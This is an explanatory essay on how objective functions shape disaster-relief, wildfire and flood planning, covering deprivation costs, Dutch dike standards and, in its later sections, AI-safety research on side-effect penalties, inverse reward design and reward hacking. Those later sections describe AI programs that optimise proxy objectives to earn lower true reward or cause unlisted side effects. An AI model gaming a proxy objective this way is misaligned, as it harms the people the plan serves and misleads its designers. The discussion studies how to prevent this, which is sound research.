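In this invented example, a truck makes one trip a day for six days, to a near village or a far one. A trip to the near village costs 1, and a trip to the far one costs 4. Both villages received supplies the day before the first trip. A planner that counts only transport costs sends the truck to the near village every day, so the far village gets nothing.

A penalty of 1 for each village that gets no delivery on a given day would not fix the problem, because it adds the same amount to every schedule. One truck always leaves exactly one village unsupplied, so the total is always 6. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would only make the total 6,000. A reviewer who searched for the break-even value would never find one, and might wrongly conclude that hardship does not matter to this decision.

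Now suppose the daily penalty is the square of the number of days since the village's last delivery. If every trip goes to the near village, the far one's penalties are 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 + 36 = 91, and transport brings the total to 97. If the truck alternates between the villages, neither waits more than a day, so the penalties add up to 6. Transport adds 15, for a total of 21.

The lowest possible score is 21. Alternating reaches it, and so does going to the far village only on days 2 and 5, which saves 3 in transport but adds 3 in penalties. Changing the shape of the penalty function changes the plan.

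| Daily penalty after *n* days without a delivery | Total if every trip goes near | Lowest possible total | Far trips in the best schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| *n* | 27 | 19 | 1 or 2 |
| *n*² | 97 | 21 | 2 or 3 |
| *n*³ | 447 | 21 | 3 |

The scale of the penalty matters less once its shape is reasonable. If a constant *w* multiplies the squared penalty, the planner abandons the far village only when *w* is below about 0.04. It sends one trip there when *w* is between 0.04 and 0.27, two when *w* is between 0.27 and 1, and three when *w* is above 1. Even if the estimate of hardship were ten times too low, the planner would still send a truck to the far village.

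### Deprivation cost

In *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*, Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013) argue that relief planners should include hardship directly in the objective by minimising *social cost*, the sum of logistics cost and *deprivation cost*. They define deprivation cost as the economic value of the suffering people endure because they lack a good or service.

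Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras (2016), in *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics*, build this into a detailed model of trucks, stocks and routes. For one good, their objective is

transport cost + Σ<sub>deliveries</sub> P × g(t) + Σ<sub>places</sub> P × g(s)

Here P is the number of people at a place, t is how long they had waited when a delivery arrived, and s is how long they have been waiting when the plan ends. The function g gives the cost per person of a wait, and it rises faster as the wait gets longer.

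The last sum is easy to forget. Without it, the model counts hardship only when a delivery ends it, so a village that never gets a delivery adds nothing to the total. In the two-village example, sending every trip to the near village would again be the best plan, with a total of 6, however large the penalty.

Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras also summarise the 2013 paper's criticisms of the usual substitutes. A rule that every village must get a minimum number of deliveries may be impossible to meet when supplies are short, so modellers loosen it until some plan fits, which makes the result arbitrary. A low constant penalty lets the planner skip distant places. Minimising unmet demand ignores urgency, because it treats a village that has waited four days like one that has waited a few hours. It also assumes that demand accumulates, although someone who has not eaten for three days cannot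 eat three days' food when the truck arrives.

With deprivation cost in the objective, the planner doesn't have to set a level of service beforehand. It gives the best service its trucks allow, and if it can meet every need on time, the objective reduces to minimizing travel cost. However, the calculation is harder. Each delivery resets the waiting time at one place and lengthens it everywhere else, so the value of a trip depends on all the trips before it. Several standard search methods failed on the full model, and the researchers had to design approximate ones.

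### Estimating the cost of a wait

Disasters destroy the markets in which people would normally buy water and food, so researchers estimate g from surveys. *Econometric estimation of deprivation cost functions* (Holguín-Veras, Amaya-Leal and colleagues) used contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay, and found that the cost of going without drinking water was not proportional to the time spent without it. *Discrete choice approach for assessing deprivation cost in humanitarian relief operations* (Cantillo, Serrano and colleagues, 2018) instead inferred the cost from people's choices between options.

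The methods produce different curves. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) describes one function that takes death after five days without water as its limit, and an exponential curve fitted it best. A Box-Cox curve was the best fit for responses to a survey about hypothetical water outages. This is a flexible form in which the data determine how sharply the curve bends.

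*Deprivation Cost Function Analysis Through Disaster Relief Supply Model* (2026) put seven published deprivation cost functions into the same stock-planning model and tested it on a real case. The choice of function changed the total cost by up to 99.9% and also changed how much of the population's need the plan met. The function a designer copies from an earlier paper can therefore greatly affect the plan.

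*A Novel Approach to Include Social Costs in Humanitarian Objective Functions* (Diehlmann, Hiemsch and colleagues, 2020) shows how a borrowed function can mislead. In its example, a plane carries water for two cities 200 kilometres apart, with 600 people in city A and 200 in city B. The plane lands in one city, and trucks take the rest of the water to the other. The road from A to B is poor, so that journey costs twice as much and takes twice as long as the journey from B to A.

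| Landing place | Transport | Deprivation | Total | Total if deprivation costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | €560 | €1,114 | €1,674 | €3,902 |
| City B | €280 | €1,377 | €1,657 | €4,411 |

B is better by €17 with the original function, but tripling the function makes A better by €509. Published functions for the same good can differ between countries by a factor of three or more. An increase of 6.5% is enough to change the choice here because the two options start almost level, so this example doesn't show that the function's scale usually matters, only that it can.

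Diehlmann and colleagues also object that simply adding the costs assumes every relief organisation values a euro of its own budget the same as a euro of somebody's suffering. They propose rescaling transport and deprivation costs so that each runs from 0 for the best value among the efficient plans to 1 for the worst, and letting the decision-maker choose the weights. This makes the trade-off visible, but it discards the amounts. With only two efficient plans, each scores 0 on one cost and 1 on the other, so equal weights always produce a tie, whether the difference in suffering is €263 or €263 million. Officials who use this method should see the original figures beside the rescaled ones.

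### Small villages and expensive trips

A steep deprivation cost partly protects the people who have waited longest. *The Stochastic Dynamic Post-Disaster Inventory Allocation Problem with Trucks and UAVs* (2023) lists this as an advantage. But *Equity and deprivation costs in humanitarian logistics* (Gutjahr and Fischer, 2018) proves that minimising total deprivation cost on a fixed budget can lead to arbitrarily unfair plans.

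Differences in population can cause this. Suppose the near village has 1,800 people and the far one has 90, and each village's squared penalty is scaled in proportion to its population. The near village's penalty stays the same as before. The total is then about 10.6 if every trip goes to the near village and about 11.0 if one trip goes to the far village. The planner therefore leaves 90 people without supplies for six days, even though it gives each of them the same weight as each person in the near village.

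Gutjahr and Fischer address this by adding a term proportional to the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone is equally well off. On data from the 2015 Nepal earthquake, this greatly reduced inequality while raising average deprivation only very slightly. *Dynamics of Deprivation Cost in Last Mile Distribution*, a dissertation, instead minimises the largest deprivation cost at any delivery. That rule would send the truck to the 90 villagers, but it ignores how many people elsewhere wait longer as a result.

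Recent planners still differ in how they account for hardship. *A Branch-and-Price Algorithm for Fast and Equitable Last-Mile Relief Aid Distribution* (Mostajabdaveh, Salman and Gutjahr, 2025) treats speed and fairness as separate goals and measures fairness with a Gini index of unmet demand. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a household aid planner that ranks plans by welfare gained per dollar, which favours households whose welfare rises most per dollar. The planner left out 64% of the households in the worst phases of need in the paper's data for Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, and 23% in its data for Kismayo, Somalia. The paper recommends using a separate measure of need to decide who is eligible, and using the planner only to decide what each eligible household gets.

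Anti-poverty programmes have a version of the flat-penalty problem. A planner that minimises the number of people below a poverty line gains nothing by helping someone who stays below it, so it starts with those who need only a few cents to cross it. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) therefore also studies policies that minimise the total shortfall below the line. It calls these only weakly equitable, presumably because a dollar reduces the shortfall equally whether it goes to the poorest person or to someone near the line.

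### Wildfires under four sets of priorities

Everyone in relief work agrees that hunger is bad, whereas people disagree about whether a forest fire is itself a loss. A fire fills the air with smoke and can destroy timber, but it also burns off undergrowth that would feed a worse fire later.

McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC*, studied this choice for part of the Deschutes National Forest in Oregon. Their simulator divides the forest into about a million cells and combines models of lightning, weather, fire spread and tree growth over 100 years. Each time lightning starts a fire, the planner either suppresses it or lets it burn.

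A policy is a decision tree with questions about whether rain or snow will probably end the fire within eight days, how much of the forest holds heavy fuel, how severe the fire conditions are, and how close the date is to either end of the fire season. The planner can adjust 14 thresholds in these questions. Simulating a century can take seven hours, so the researchers built a faster substitute that joins pieces of earlier runs. The search method, SMAC, uses the scores of policies it has already tried to predict which others are worth trying.

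The objective has five possible parts: the cost of fighting fires, timber revenue, smoky days, the vegetation's departure from an ecological target, and its departure from the kind of forest that hikers and campers prefer. The last two are penalties that rise with the square of the departure. McGregor and colleagues combined the parts in different ways to represent different interests.

| Interest | What its objective counts | Best policy found |
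|---|---|---|
| Politics | Leaves out the cost of fighting fires | Lets most fires burn |
| Timber companies | Timber revenue and the cost of fighting fires | Lets most fires burn |
| Home owners | Smoke and recreation | Suppresses about 80% |
| Composite | The unweighted sum of everything | Lets most fires burn |

The political and timber policies match for different reasons. Burning brings the forest closer to its ecological target, which the political objective rewards, and in this simulator it also increases the timber harvest. Home owners' two goals conflict, since putting out every fire is better for avoiding smoke but letting some burn is better for recreation. According to McGregor and colleagues, an objective with only one of the five parts tends to produce a policy of suppressing every fire or none.

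The researchers checked each policy with at least 50 runs of the full simulator. Only the home owners' policy clearly beat the alternatives, which included suppressing every fire and suppressing none. The other results support a general preference for letting fires burn, but not the exact thresholds.

None of the five parts of the objective counts burned houses or deaths. In the study, the best policy for home owners lets a fifth of fires burn, but that might change if the objective included their houses. A forest manager would have to add burned houses and deaths to the objective before using the study's recommendations near a town.

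*Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (2026) plans where to send fire crews and reports its results in acres saved. Its plans save roughly 150,000 to 200,000 acres compared with sending no crews, according to its own fire-spread model. Acres saved, like the count of evacuees in the Hawkesbury-Nepean model, are more useful for deciding how to act than whether to act, because an acre of cleared undergrowth counts the same as an acre of burned homes.

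### Water depth and damage

Flood planners usually estimate damage from a curve that gives the share of a building's value lost at each depth of water. The curve often rises quickly and then flattens, because the first metre of water ruins floors, wiring and furniture. Deaths tend to rise slowly at first and then quickly, because most people survive shallow water but far fewer survive water over their heads.

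The two shapes can lead to opposite plans. In an invented example, engineers can either let a flood spread 1 metre deep over two equal villages of 1,000 people each, or send all the water into one of them, where it will be 2 metres deep.

| Depth | Property lost | Residents killed if nobody leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 40% | 0.1% |
| 2 metres | 70% | 1% |

Spreading the water across both villages destroys property equal to 80% of one village's total and kills 2 people. Concentrating it in one destroys only 70% but kills 10. A planner that counts only property damage therefore floods one village deeply. If each death counts as €7 million, the eight extra deaths outweigh the property saved unless each village's buildings are worth more than €560 million. If everyone can leave in time, concentrating the water is again better because it destroys less property, but the designer has to ask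 whether one village should bear the whole loss for both.

Using average depths also causes errors. If half the houses in a district are dry and half stand in 2 metres of water, the average depth is 1 metre and the curve gives a loss of 40%, but the true loss is 35%. The average depth also gives a death rate of 0.1%, when the true rate is 0.5%. The planner should apply the curves to each location and add up the results.

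### Dutch dike heights

In February 1953 a North Sea storm flooded the south-western Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The government appointed a commission, and *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, by the mathematician Van Dantzig (1956), calculated how high the dikes should be. Records from Hook of Holland suggested that the yearly chance of the sea exceeding a given level falls by a constant proportion for each metre added to that level. Raising a dike by X metres therefore cuts the yearly chance of a flood from p₀ to p₀e<sup>−αX</sup>.

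His simplest model assumes that a flood destroys everything behind the dike, with a total value of V. Heightening costs a fixed amount I₀ plus k per metre. At an interest rate r, a fund to pay for all expected future floods needs p₀Ve<sup>−αX</sup>/r, so the total to minimise is

I₀ + kX + p₀Ve<sup>−αX</sup>/r

At the best height, the last centimetre costs exactly as much as it saves in expected damage, which gives

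X = (1/α) ln(αp₀V / rk)

Because the best height depends on the logarithm of V, large errors in V cause only small errors in the height. With α = 2.6 per metre, one of van Dantzig's cautious estimates, doubling V raises the best height by about 27 centimetres. After allowing for economic growth and slowly sinking land, he concluded that a height of roughly 6 metres would be safe enough, compared with 4.25 metres at the time.

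Later work revised the recommendations for how dike height should change over time. Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong", because it returns to the same flood probability after every investment. As a country grows richer, a flood destroys more, so the probability has to keep falling. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* derives a formula for the best schedule, which raises the dike at regular intervals. Large, infrequent increases make sense because each project has a fixed cost.

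The first standards were less systematic than the formula. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) reports that the commission balanced costs against benefits only for Central Holland, where it recommended a standard of 1 in 10,000 per year. The commission set the other coastal standards by comparing potential damage with Central Holland's, without counting the cost of the dikes. In 1993 another committee gave great weight to the environmental damage from earlier dike works along the rivers, and considered no river standard stricter than 1 in 1,250.

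Kind calculated new standards for the whole country, using more than 600 simulated floods. River floods would be up to 4 or 5 metres deep, deeper than most coastal ones, so along the Rhine and Meuse the best standards were stricter than the legal ones, while in parts of the north and south-west they were looser. The analysis did not support a 2008 proposal to make every standard at least ten times stricter.

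| Area | Damage from a flood in 2050 | Cost of making floods ten times rarer | Best standard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Rotterdam (14-3) | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe (43) | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 1 in 2,700 |
| Zutphen (50) | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 1 in 8,700 |

A flood in the Betuwe would do almost as much damage as one near Rotterdam, but the Betuwe would flood five times as often because its long dikes make protection expensive. This is efficient overall but protects residents unequally. The government therefore also commissioned a study of each resident's risk of dying in a flood, and planned to use both studies when it set the new standards.

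### Deaths and distress in the Dutch calculations

Van Dantzig did not want to put a value on a life. He considered using what the state spent to save lives elsewhere, such as at railway crossings, but the amounts varied too much. Doubling the 1953 material loss of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders to cover the deaths would have implied about 1 million guilders per death, far more than he thought anyone would accept as a general rule. Any sum that seemed acceptable raised the calculated dike height by a barely noticeable amount. With his parameters, adding a tenth to the estimated flood loss raises it by less than 4 centimetres.

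He therefore suggested multiplying V by a single factor to cover lives, disease, social disorder and the shock of a flood, and left the choice of factor to the responsible authorities. In one calculation he used a factor of 2. This method is simple and makes clear who decides, but it values lives lost in proportion to the property around them, so it would assign less to the deaths in a poor, crowded polder than to those in a rich, sparsely populated one.

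Kind priced these losses separately, using surveys in which Dutch households chose between options. The values were about €7 million for a statistical life, €100,000 for a serious injury and €2,500 for the stress and inconvenience of each person evacuated. Together, these losses made up about 30% of total damage on average. The best standard is roughly proportional to damage, so omitting them would weaken a standard of 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 2,800, a difference of 14 centimetres in dike height at van Dantzig's α.

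The same figures would have a larger effect in an evacuation plan. At €2,500 per person, the distress of evacuating 10,000 people would be valued at €25 million, equivalent to about 3.6 deaths. In the invented ten-zone flood, adding that cost alone would change the best plan from evacuating ten zones to evacuating two. However, the survey asked about floods, and a precautionary night in a school hall is presumably less distressing than fleeing a flood that destroys the house.

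Environmental damage added only 2% to 6%. The Netherlands had no standard method for valuing damage to nature and heritage, so Kind relied on one earlier study based on repair costs and temporary loss of use. The low figure is weak evidence that the loss is small, because this method leaves out damage that cannot be repaired.

The results are also uncertain. On average, the top of Kind's 80% range for the best standard is five times the bottom, mainly because estimates of future damage vary widely. The ranking of areas is more reliable than the standard for any one of them.

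### Counting a loss twice

Adding terms one at a time can count the same harm twice, much as adding up lost tourism revenue in 2001 overstated the national loss. Van Dantzig's V already includes the costs of moving people and lost production. He suggested multiplying the value of the goods by 1.2 as an approximate allowance for these costs. The factor for lives and disorder then multiplies the total, so some of the disruption may be counted twice.

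Deprivation costs carry a similar risk. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras intend their function to cover deaths from thirst or hunger, so a designer who also added a value of a statistical life for each of those deaths would count them twice. But a function estimated from a survey about short water cuts may not cover deaths, and without the separate value the model would leave them out. The designer therefore needs to check what the survey asked before deciding whether to add that value.

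If the state pays for a ruined house, the loss moves from the owner to taxpayers, so the objective should count the house only once. Who pays can still matter, because a loss that bankrupts one family does more harm than the same sum spread over a country. For this reason, Kind added 8% to material damage, assuming that the state would repay 75% of losses, although Dutch law did not guarantee any particular share. If the state repaid only 50%, the addition would be 41%.

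### Losses that cannot be undone

Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras assume that a delivery returns people to the condition they were in before the shortage. If a village goes hungry for five days and then gets a delivery, the planner treats its next missed delivery like one in a village that has always had food. The researchers acknowledge that deprivation can do permanent damage, which they call the *hysteretic* case, but they leave it out because it is harder to compute. A designer could approximate it by giving extra weight to people who have already gone without, especially small children and the sick.

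The model also forbids deliveries to places that have gone without water for longer than a person could survive, on the assumption that everyone there has died. In a real emergency the records may be wrong, or the villagers may have found another well, so it is safer to send someone to check.

Van Dantzig saw that floods can cross a similar threshold. As more land floods, fewer resources remain to house people, feed them and drain the water. Beyond some point the country could no longer reclaim part of the land, and the loss would jump. He could not estimate that point. A planner that adds up separate damage estimates for each polder would miss the jump, so its designer should also test floods that hit many polders at once.

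## Planning when some costs are still unlisted

Even after people have listed, tested and weighted every cost they can think of, a planner's objective will probably still omit something. Researchers have developed several ways to limit the resulting damage. A designer can penalise plans for changing things the goal does not mention, make the planner cautious where the objective is unreliable, keep it close to a policy that people already trust, or require a person's approval before any large or irreversible step. Most of these methods come from research on robots and game-playing programs, which can usually do nothing safely, whereas in a disaster doing nothing may be the most harmful option.

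### Penalising changes in what is possible later

The simplest penalty counts how much of the world a plan changes. It treats pushing a box across a room like wedging the box into a corner for good, although anyone can push the first box back. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested an alternative called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). It penalises an action for changing how well the program could pursue other goals afterwards. Breaking a factory's conveyor belt changes that a lot, while walking across the factory floor changes it very little. The score for taking action a in situation s becomes

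R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|

Here R is the ordinary score and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. There are n other goals, and Q<sub>i</sub> is the best total the program could still achieve on goal i after the action. The constant λ scales the penalty. The other goals don't have to resemble anything people want, because damage tends to make most goals harder to reach.

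Turner and colleagues used SafeLife, a game on a large grid where cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The program earns points for building or removing certain patterns. The objective ignores green patterns, but a separate score records how much the program disturbs them. The researchers used only one other goal, which a neural network generated after 100,000 steps of random exploration.

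In the task where new cells appear at random, the AUP program earned 111% of an ordinary program's points and caused 39% of its side effects. In three calmer tasks, it caused 28%, 63% and about 75% of the ordinary program's side effects. A program penalised for any difference from the starting grid caused fewer side effects than the AUP program in two of the calmer tasks, but it usually earned no points in the task with random cells. A flood is more like the task with random cells, since much of the change happens whatever the planner does.

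The result also depends on λ, which Turner and colleagues normally raised to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the program became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

The same can happen in the invented ten-zone flood. A fixed penalty for each zone evacuated stands in for the harms nobody has listed. If the penalty is 1.5 death-equivalents, the planner evacuates three zones, which is the best plan. If it is above 10, the planner evacuates nobody, even though 10 people are likely to die in zone 1. The designer no longer has to name each harm but still has to guess how large the unlisted harms are in total.

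### Keeping future tasks possible

Another approach is to reward a program for being able to return to its starting point, so that it avoids irreversible actions. This fails when the task itself requires one. For example, a program making an omelette has to break eggs. Breaking the first egg loses it the whole reward, so the reward no longer discourages other irreversible actions, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

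Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead reward the program for leaving many possible next tasks open. The extra reward in situation s is

β D(s) Σ<sub>i</sub> F(i) E[γ<sup>N<sub>i</sub>(s)</sup>]

F(i) is the chance that task i comes next, and N<sub>i</sub>(s) is the number of steps needed to complete it from s. Because γ is slightly less than 1, a task that takes longer counts for less, and an impossible one counts for nothing. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. The researchers give every possible goal state the same chance of coming next, and set β to the highest value at which the program still completes its current task.

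This reward can cause its own side effect, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. If a diner is about to eat sushi, every future task that needs the sushi will soon be impossible, so the program gains by taking the sushi away. To prevent interference, the researchers compare the program's situation with the one that a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing, would have produced. In a world without chance events, the program gets credit for a future task only up to the level the baseline would have achieved, so it gains nothing by saving sushi that the diner would otherwise have eaten.

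They tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, a vase stands on the shortest route. In another, the program has to push a box out of its way and can either leave it movable or trap it in a corner. In a third, it collects coins among boxes that it can trap.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vases broken | Boxes trapped | Boxes trapped while collecting two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
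| For reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory when the researchers added a third coin and a third box. A neural network could estimate the future-task reward on the larger grid, but the program using that estimate still caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for the program with no extra reward.

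### Protecting other people's goals

A program that preserves its own options may still harm other people. If a tall robot puts a tool on a high shelf, it can still reach the tool, but a shorter person cannot. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues therefore count the goals that a plan prevents others from achieving.

Their planners are symbolic, which means they describe the world as a list of facts that are true or false. The designer supplies a list of goals g that other agents i might want to reach, each with a weight w. The plan's side-effect score is

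Σ w(g, i) × [1 if agent i can no longer reach g after the plan, otherwise 0]

To minimise this score, Klassen and colleagues add steps to the end of the planning problem. After the plan has achieved its own goal, the planner saves a copy of the situation. For each listed goal, it must then either find actions by which the other agent could reach that goal or accept a cost of w. It restores the saved copy before checking the next goal. An ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve the enlarged problem.

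In the wildlife example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck's direct route cuts the animals off from all three. The truck can clean up to three squares, and cleaning the right ones reopens the way to the tree and the fountain, though the raccoon has to take a different path than it had planned.

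| What the planner minimises | Facts changed | Animals' planned routes blocked | Animals' goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Facts changed | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Planned routes blocked | Not reported | 1 | Not reported | 6.5 s |
| Goals blocked | Not reported | Not reported | 1 | 38.0 s |

Minimising the number of changed facts did not help the animals, and in another test problem it made the outcome worse. The ordinary plan there changed six facts and blocked no goals, while the plan with the fewest changes changed two and blocked one.

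A flood planner could use the same method to keep roads open for ambulances or farmland usable for next year's crop. It is often easier to list what people will want to do next week than every way a plan might stop them. But the method protects only the listed goals, and Klassen and colleagues warn that protecting those could disrupt others. It also assumes that other agents wait until the plan has finished, but ambulances need the roads while it is under way. Planning can also be slow. When the researchers added two irrelevant duplicates of each object in a storage problem, the total time to find a plan that protected other agents' goals rose from 17 seconds to 102.

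### Choosing the baseline in a disaster

Suppose a river is about to flood a town, and engineers have one last chance to cut a dike and send the water over farmland. People may later want to run the town's hospital, open its school or harvest the farmland. Cutting the dike saves the hospital and the school but ruins the harvest, and doing nothing has the opposite effect. We can give each task a value of 1 if it is still possible and 0 if it is not, then average the three values.

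| Method | Doing nothing | Cutting the dike | Effect on the case for cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Future tasks, with inaction as the baseline | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1/3 | 2/3 | +1/3 |

AUP does worst because it penalises every change in what is possible, including improvements. Saving the hospital adds as much to the penalty as losing the harvest. Suppose cutting the dike saves 10 lives and the designer has multiplied these scores by 12 death-equivalents. AUP's penalty is then 12, which exceeds the 10 lives saved, so it recommends letting the town flood. With inaction as the baseline, the future-task penalty is only 4, so that method still recommends cutting the dike, but it gives no credit for the hospital or the school.

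Without a baseline, the future-task method favours both cutting the dike and taking the sushi because each action stops an event that would make future tasks impossible. Stopping such an event is interference in a restaurant, but it is the whole purpose of a flood planner. Krakovna and colleagues intend the baseline to represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe, and leave the choice of baseline to later work.

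One possible baseline is an imaginary world in which people carry on with their own plans and the river stays within its banks. All three tasks are possible in that world, so doing nothing loses two of them and cutting the dike loses one. The planner would have a reason to stop the flood but no reason to take food from diners. Someone would have to decide which events belong in the imaginary world. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments do not cover this kind of baseline.

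When the comparison starts also matters. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a program opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the program closes the door behind it. If the baseline restarts at every step, the broken vase becomes the default outcome once the door is open, so the program has no reason to close the door. It does have a reason to close it if the comparison starts while the door is still shut. A rescue crew that opens a floodgate to let a boat through creates the same problem. The designer should therefore start the comparison before the planner's first action, although in a long emergency it becomes harder to predict what would have happened without the planner.

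### Treating the objective as evidence

People who write an objective usually check that it works in the situations they have in mind, but it may not be a useful guide in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written objective as evidence about what the designer wanted, and infers from it a range of objectives the designer might have meant.

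Their method describes each plan by a list of features, such as its length or the amount of grass it crosses. An objective is a set of weights on those features. The method takes the designer's written weights, w̃, and works out the average features, φ̃, of the behaviour they produce in the situations the designer had in mind, M̃. It then gives each candidate set of weights, w, a probability of

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

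P(w) is the candidate's probability before anyone sees the written objective, and β is higher for a more reliable designer. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over all the objectives the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops a candidate from gaining probability just because it gives every behaviour a high score.

The program draws a sample of candidates from this distribution and picks the plan ξ whose worst score among them is highest:

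ξ* = argmax<sub>ξ</sub> min<sub>w</sub> w·φ(ξ)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot whose designer forgot about lava. The designer pictured terrain that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of the test map is lava. The weight on lava doesn't affect the robot's behaviour in the terrain the designer pictured, so the written objective gives no evidence about what that weight should be. Some candidate objectives penalise lava heavily, so the cautious robot goes round it.

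In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor and had to judge each square from 50 measurements. The cautious robot still avoided lava more often than one that took the objective literally. Both did worse when software first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the software sometimes misclassified lava as the target, and the cautious robot because it had to infer the possible objectives from the sorted squares, which is harder than working from the raw measurements.

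Suppose someone designs a flood planner using exercises in which no zone has a hospital. A real zone has 40 intensive-care patients. Evacuating everyone avoids 5 flood deaths, and evacuating everyone except the patients avoids 3. The exercises give no evidence about the harm of moving a patient, so the candidate values for that harm range from 0 to 0.2 death-equivalents per patient. In the worst case, moving all 40 patients does 8 death-equivalents of harm. Evacuating everyone then scores 5 − 8 = −3, compared with 3 for evacuating everyone except the patients, so the planner leaves the patients behind.

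That is the right choice only if the true price is above 0.05. If it is 0.01, evacuating everyone is worth 4.6, and the planner's caution loses 1.6 lives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, which is that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid lava but also an unexpected pot of gold.

The planner may also be cautious about the wrong thing. If its designer lists the unknown harms of acting but not those of waiting, it will wait. But leaving patients in a hospital without power is just as unfamiliar as moving them. If leaving them could do up to 0.3 death-equivalents of harm per patient, the worst case for leaving them is 3 − 12 = −9, and the cautious planner moves them.

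Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a related problem in their own method. A worst-case rule needs a reference point. If that point is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay there when it is very unsure. Comparing each plan with typical behaviour in the designer's original situations worked better in their tests. They expect the best reference point to vary from case to case.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

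Laidlaw and colleagues start from a *base policy*, a way of acting that people already find acceptable. A proxy objective is usually sensible for the behaviour its designer has seen, so they require the proxy's scores to have a positive correlation, r, with the true scores over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. They define *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does. A mediocre policy that beats the base policy therefore does not count as reward hacking.

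They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. χ² measures how differently the new and base policies spend their time. If the new policy spends a share p of its time taking a given action in a given situation, and the base policy spends a share q, then χ² is the sum of p²/q over all pairs of situations and actions, minus 1.

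Suppose r is 0.8 and the base policy imposes strict early lockdowns on 25% of days. A new policy that does so on 50% of days has a χ² of about 0.33, so its true reward is certain to improve if its proxy gain exceeds 0.35. If the base policy imposed them on only 1% of days, χ² would be about 24 and the proxy gain would have to exceed 3.0. If the base policy never imposed them, χ² would be infinite and no proxy gain would be large enough to guarantee an improvement.

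Laidlaw and colleagues' training method, ORPO, has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy in the simulator.
2. Train a second neural network to tell which policy produced each situation. Its output estimates how much more common the situation is under the current policy.
3. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward in situations that are more common under the current policy.
4. Adjust the policy to increase the reduced reward, and repeat.

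Many developers of language models instead penalise a policy for making different choices from the base policy in each situation. Small differences can add up. In the insulin simulator, a policy that often gave slightly less insulin than the base policy made similar choices at each step, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. ORPO avoids this by comparing the situations that the policies lead to.

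The table gives median true rewards, with higher numbers better. The penalised policies use the χ² penalty on situations and actions.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Full objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic, political cost omitted | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

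The penalty prevented reward hacking in all three tasks. In the traffic and insulin tasks, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement over the base policy that training on the full objective achieved. In the pandemic task, it achieved only 11%, and the best of the other penalties achieved 21%. The best policy for the pandemic may be very different from anything the base policy does, in which case a penalty for being different keeps the planner away from that best policy.

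These results use the penalty size that gave the highest true reward, but a real designer could not observe the true reward. The theory does suggest a safe upper value, the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. At that value, the pandemic policy scored −10.73 when the penalty compared only situations and −12.20 when it compared situations and actions, so neither did worse than the base policy. Too small a penalty can be dangerous. When the penalty used KL divergence, a different measure of distance, a size of 0.012 gave −10.60 and half that size gave −58.08, though results at the smaller size varied widely between training runs.

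For a disaster planner, the main difficulty is finding a base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their pandemic base policy to imitate a mix of hand-written strategies and ones governments had used against COVID-19, which nobody could have done in January 2020. In 2001, the British ministry's plan for foot-and-mouth allowed for at most ten infected farms at a time, and a planner that stayed close to it would have been little use once hundreds were infected. The method suits frequent hazards, such as seasonal floods on the same river, where past responses went reasonably well.

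### Requiring approval for large or irreversible steps

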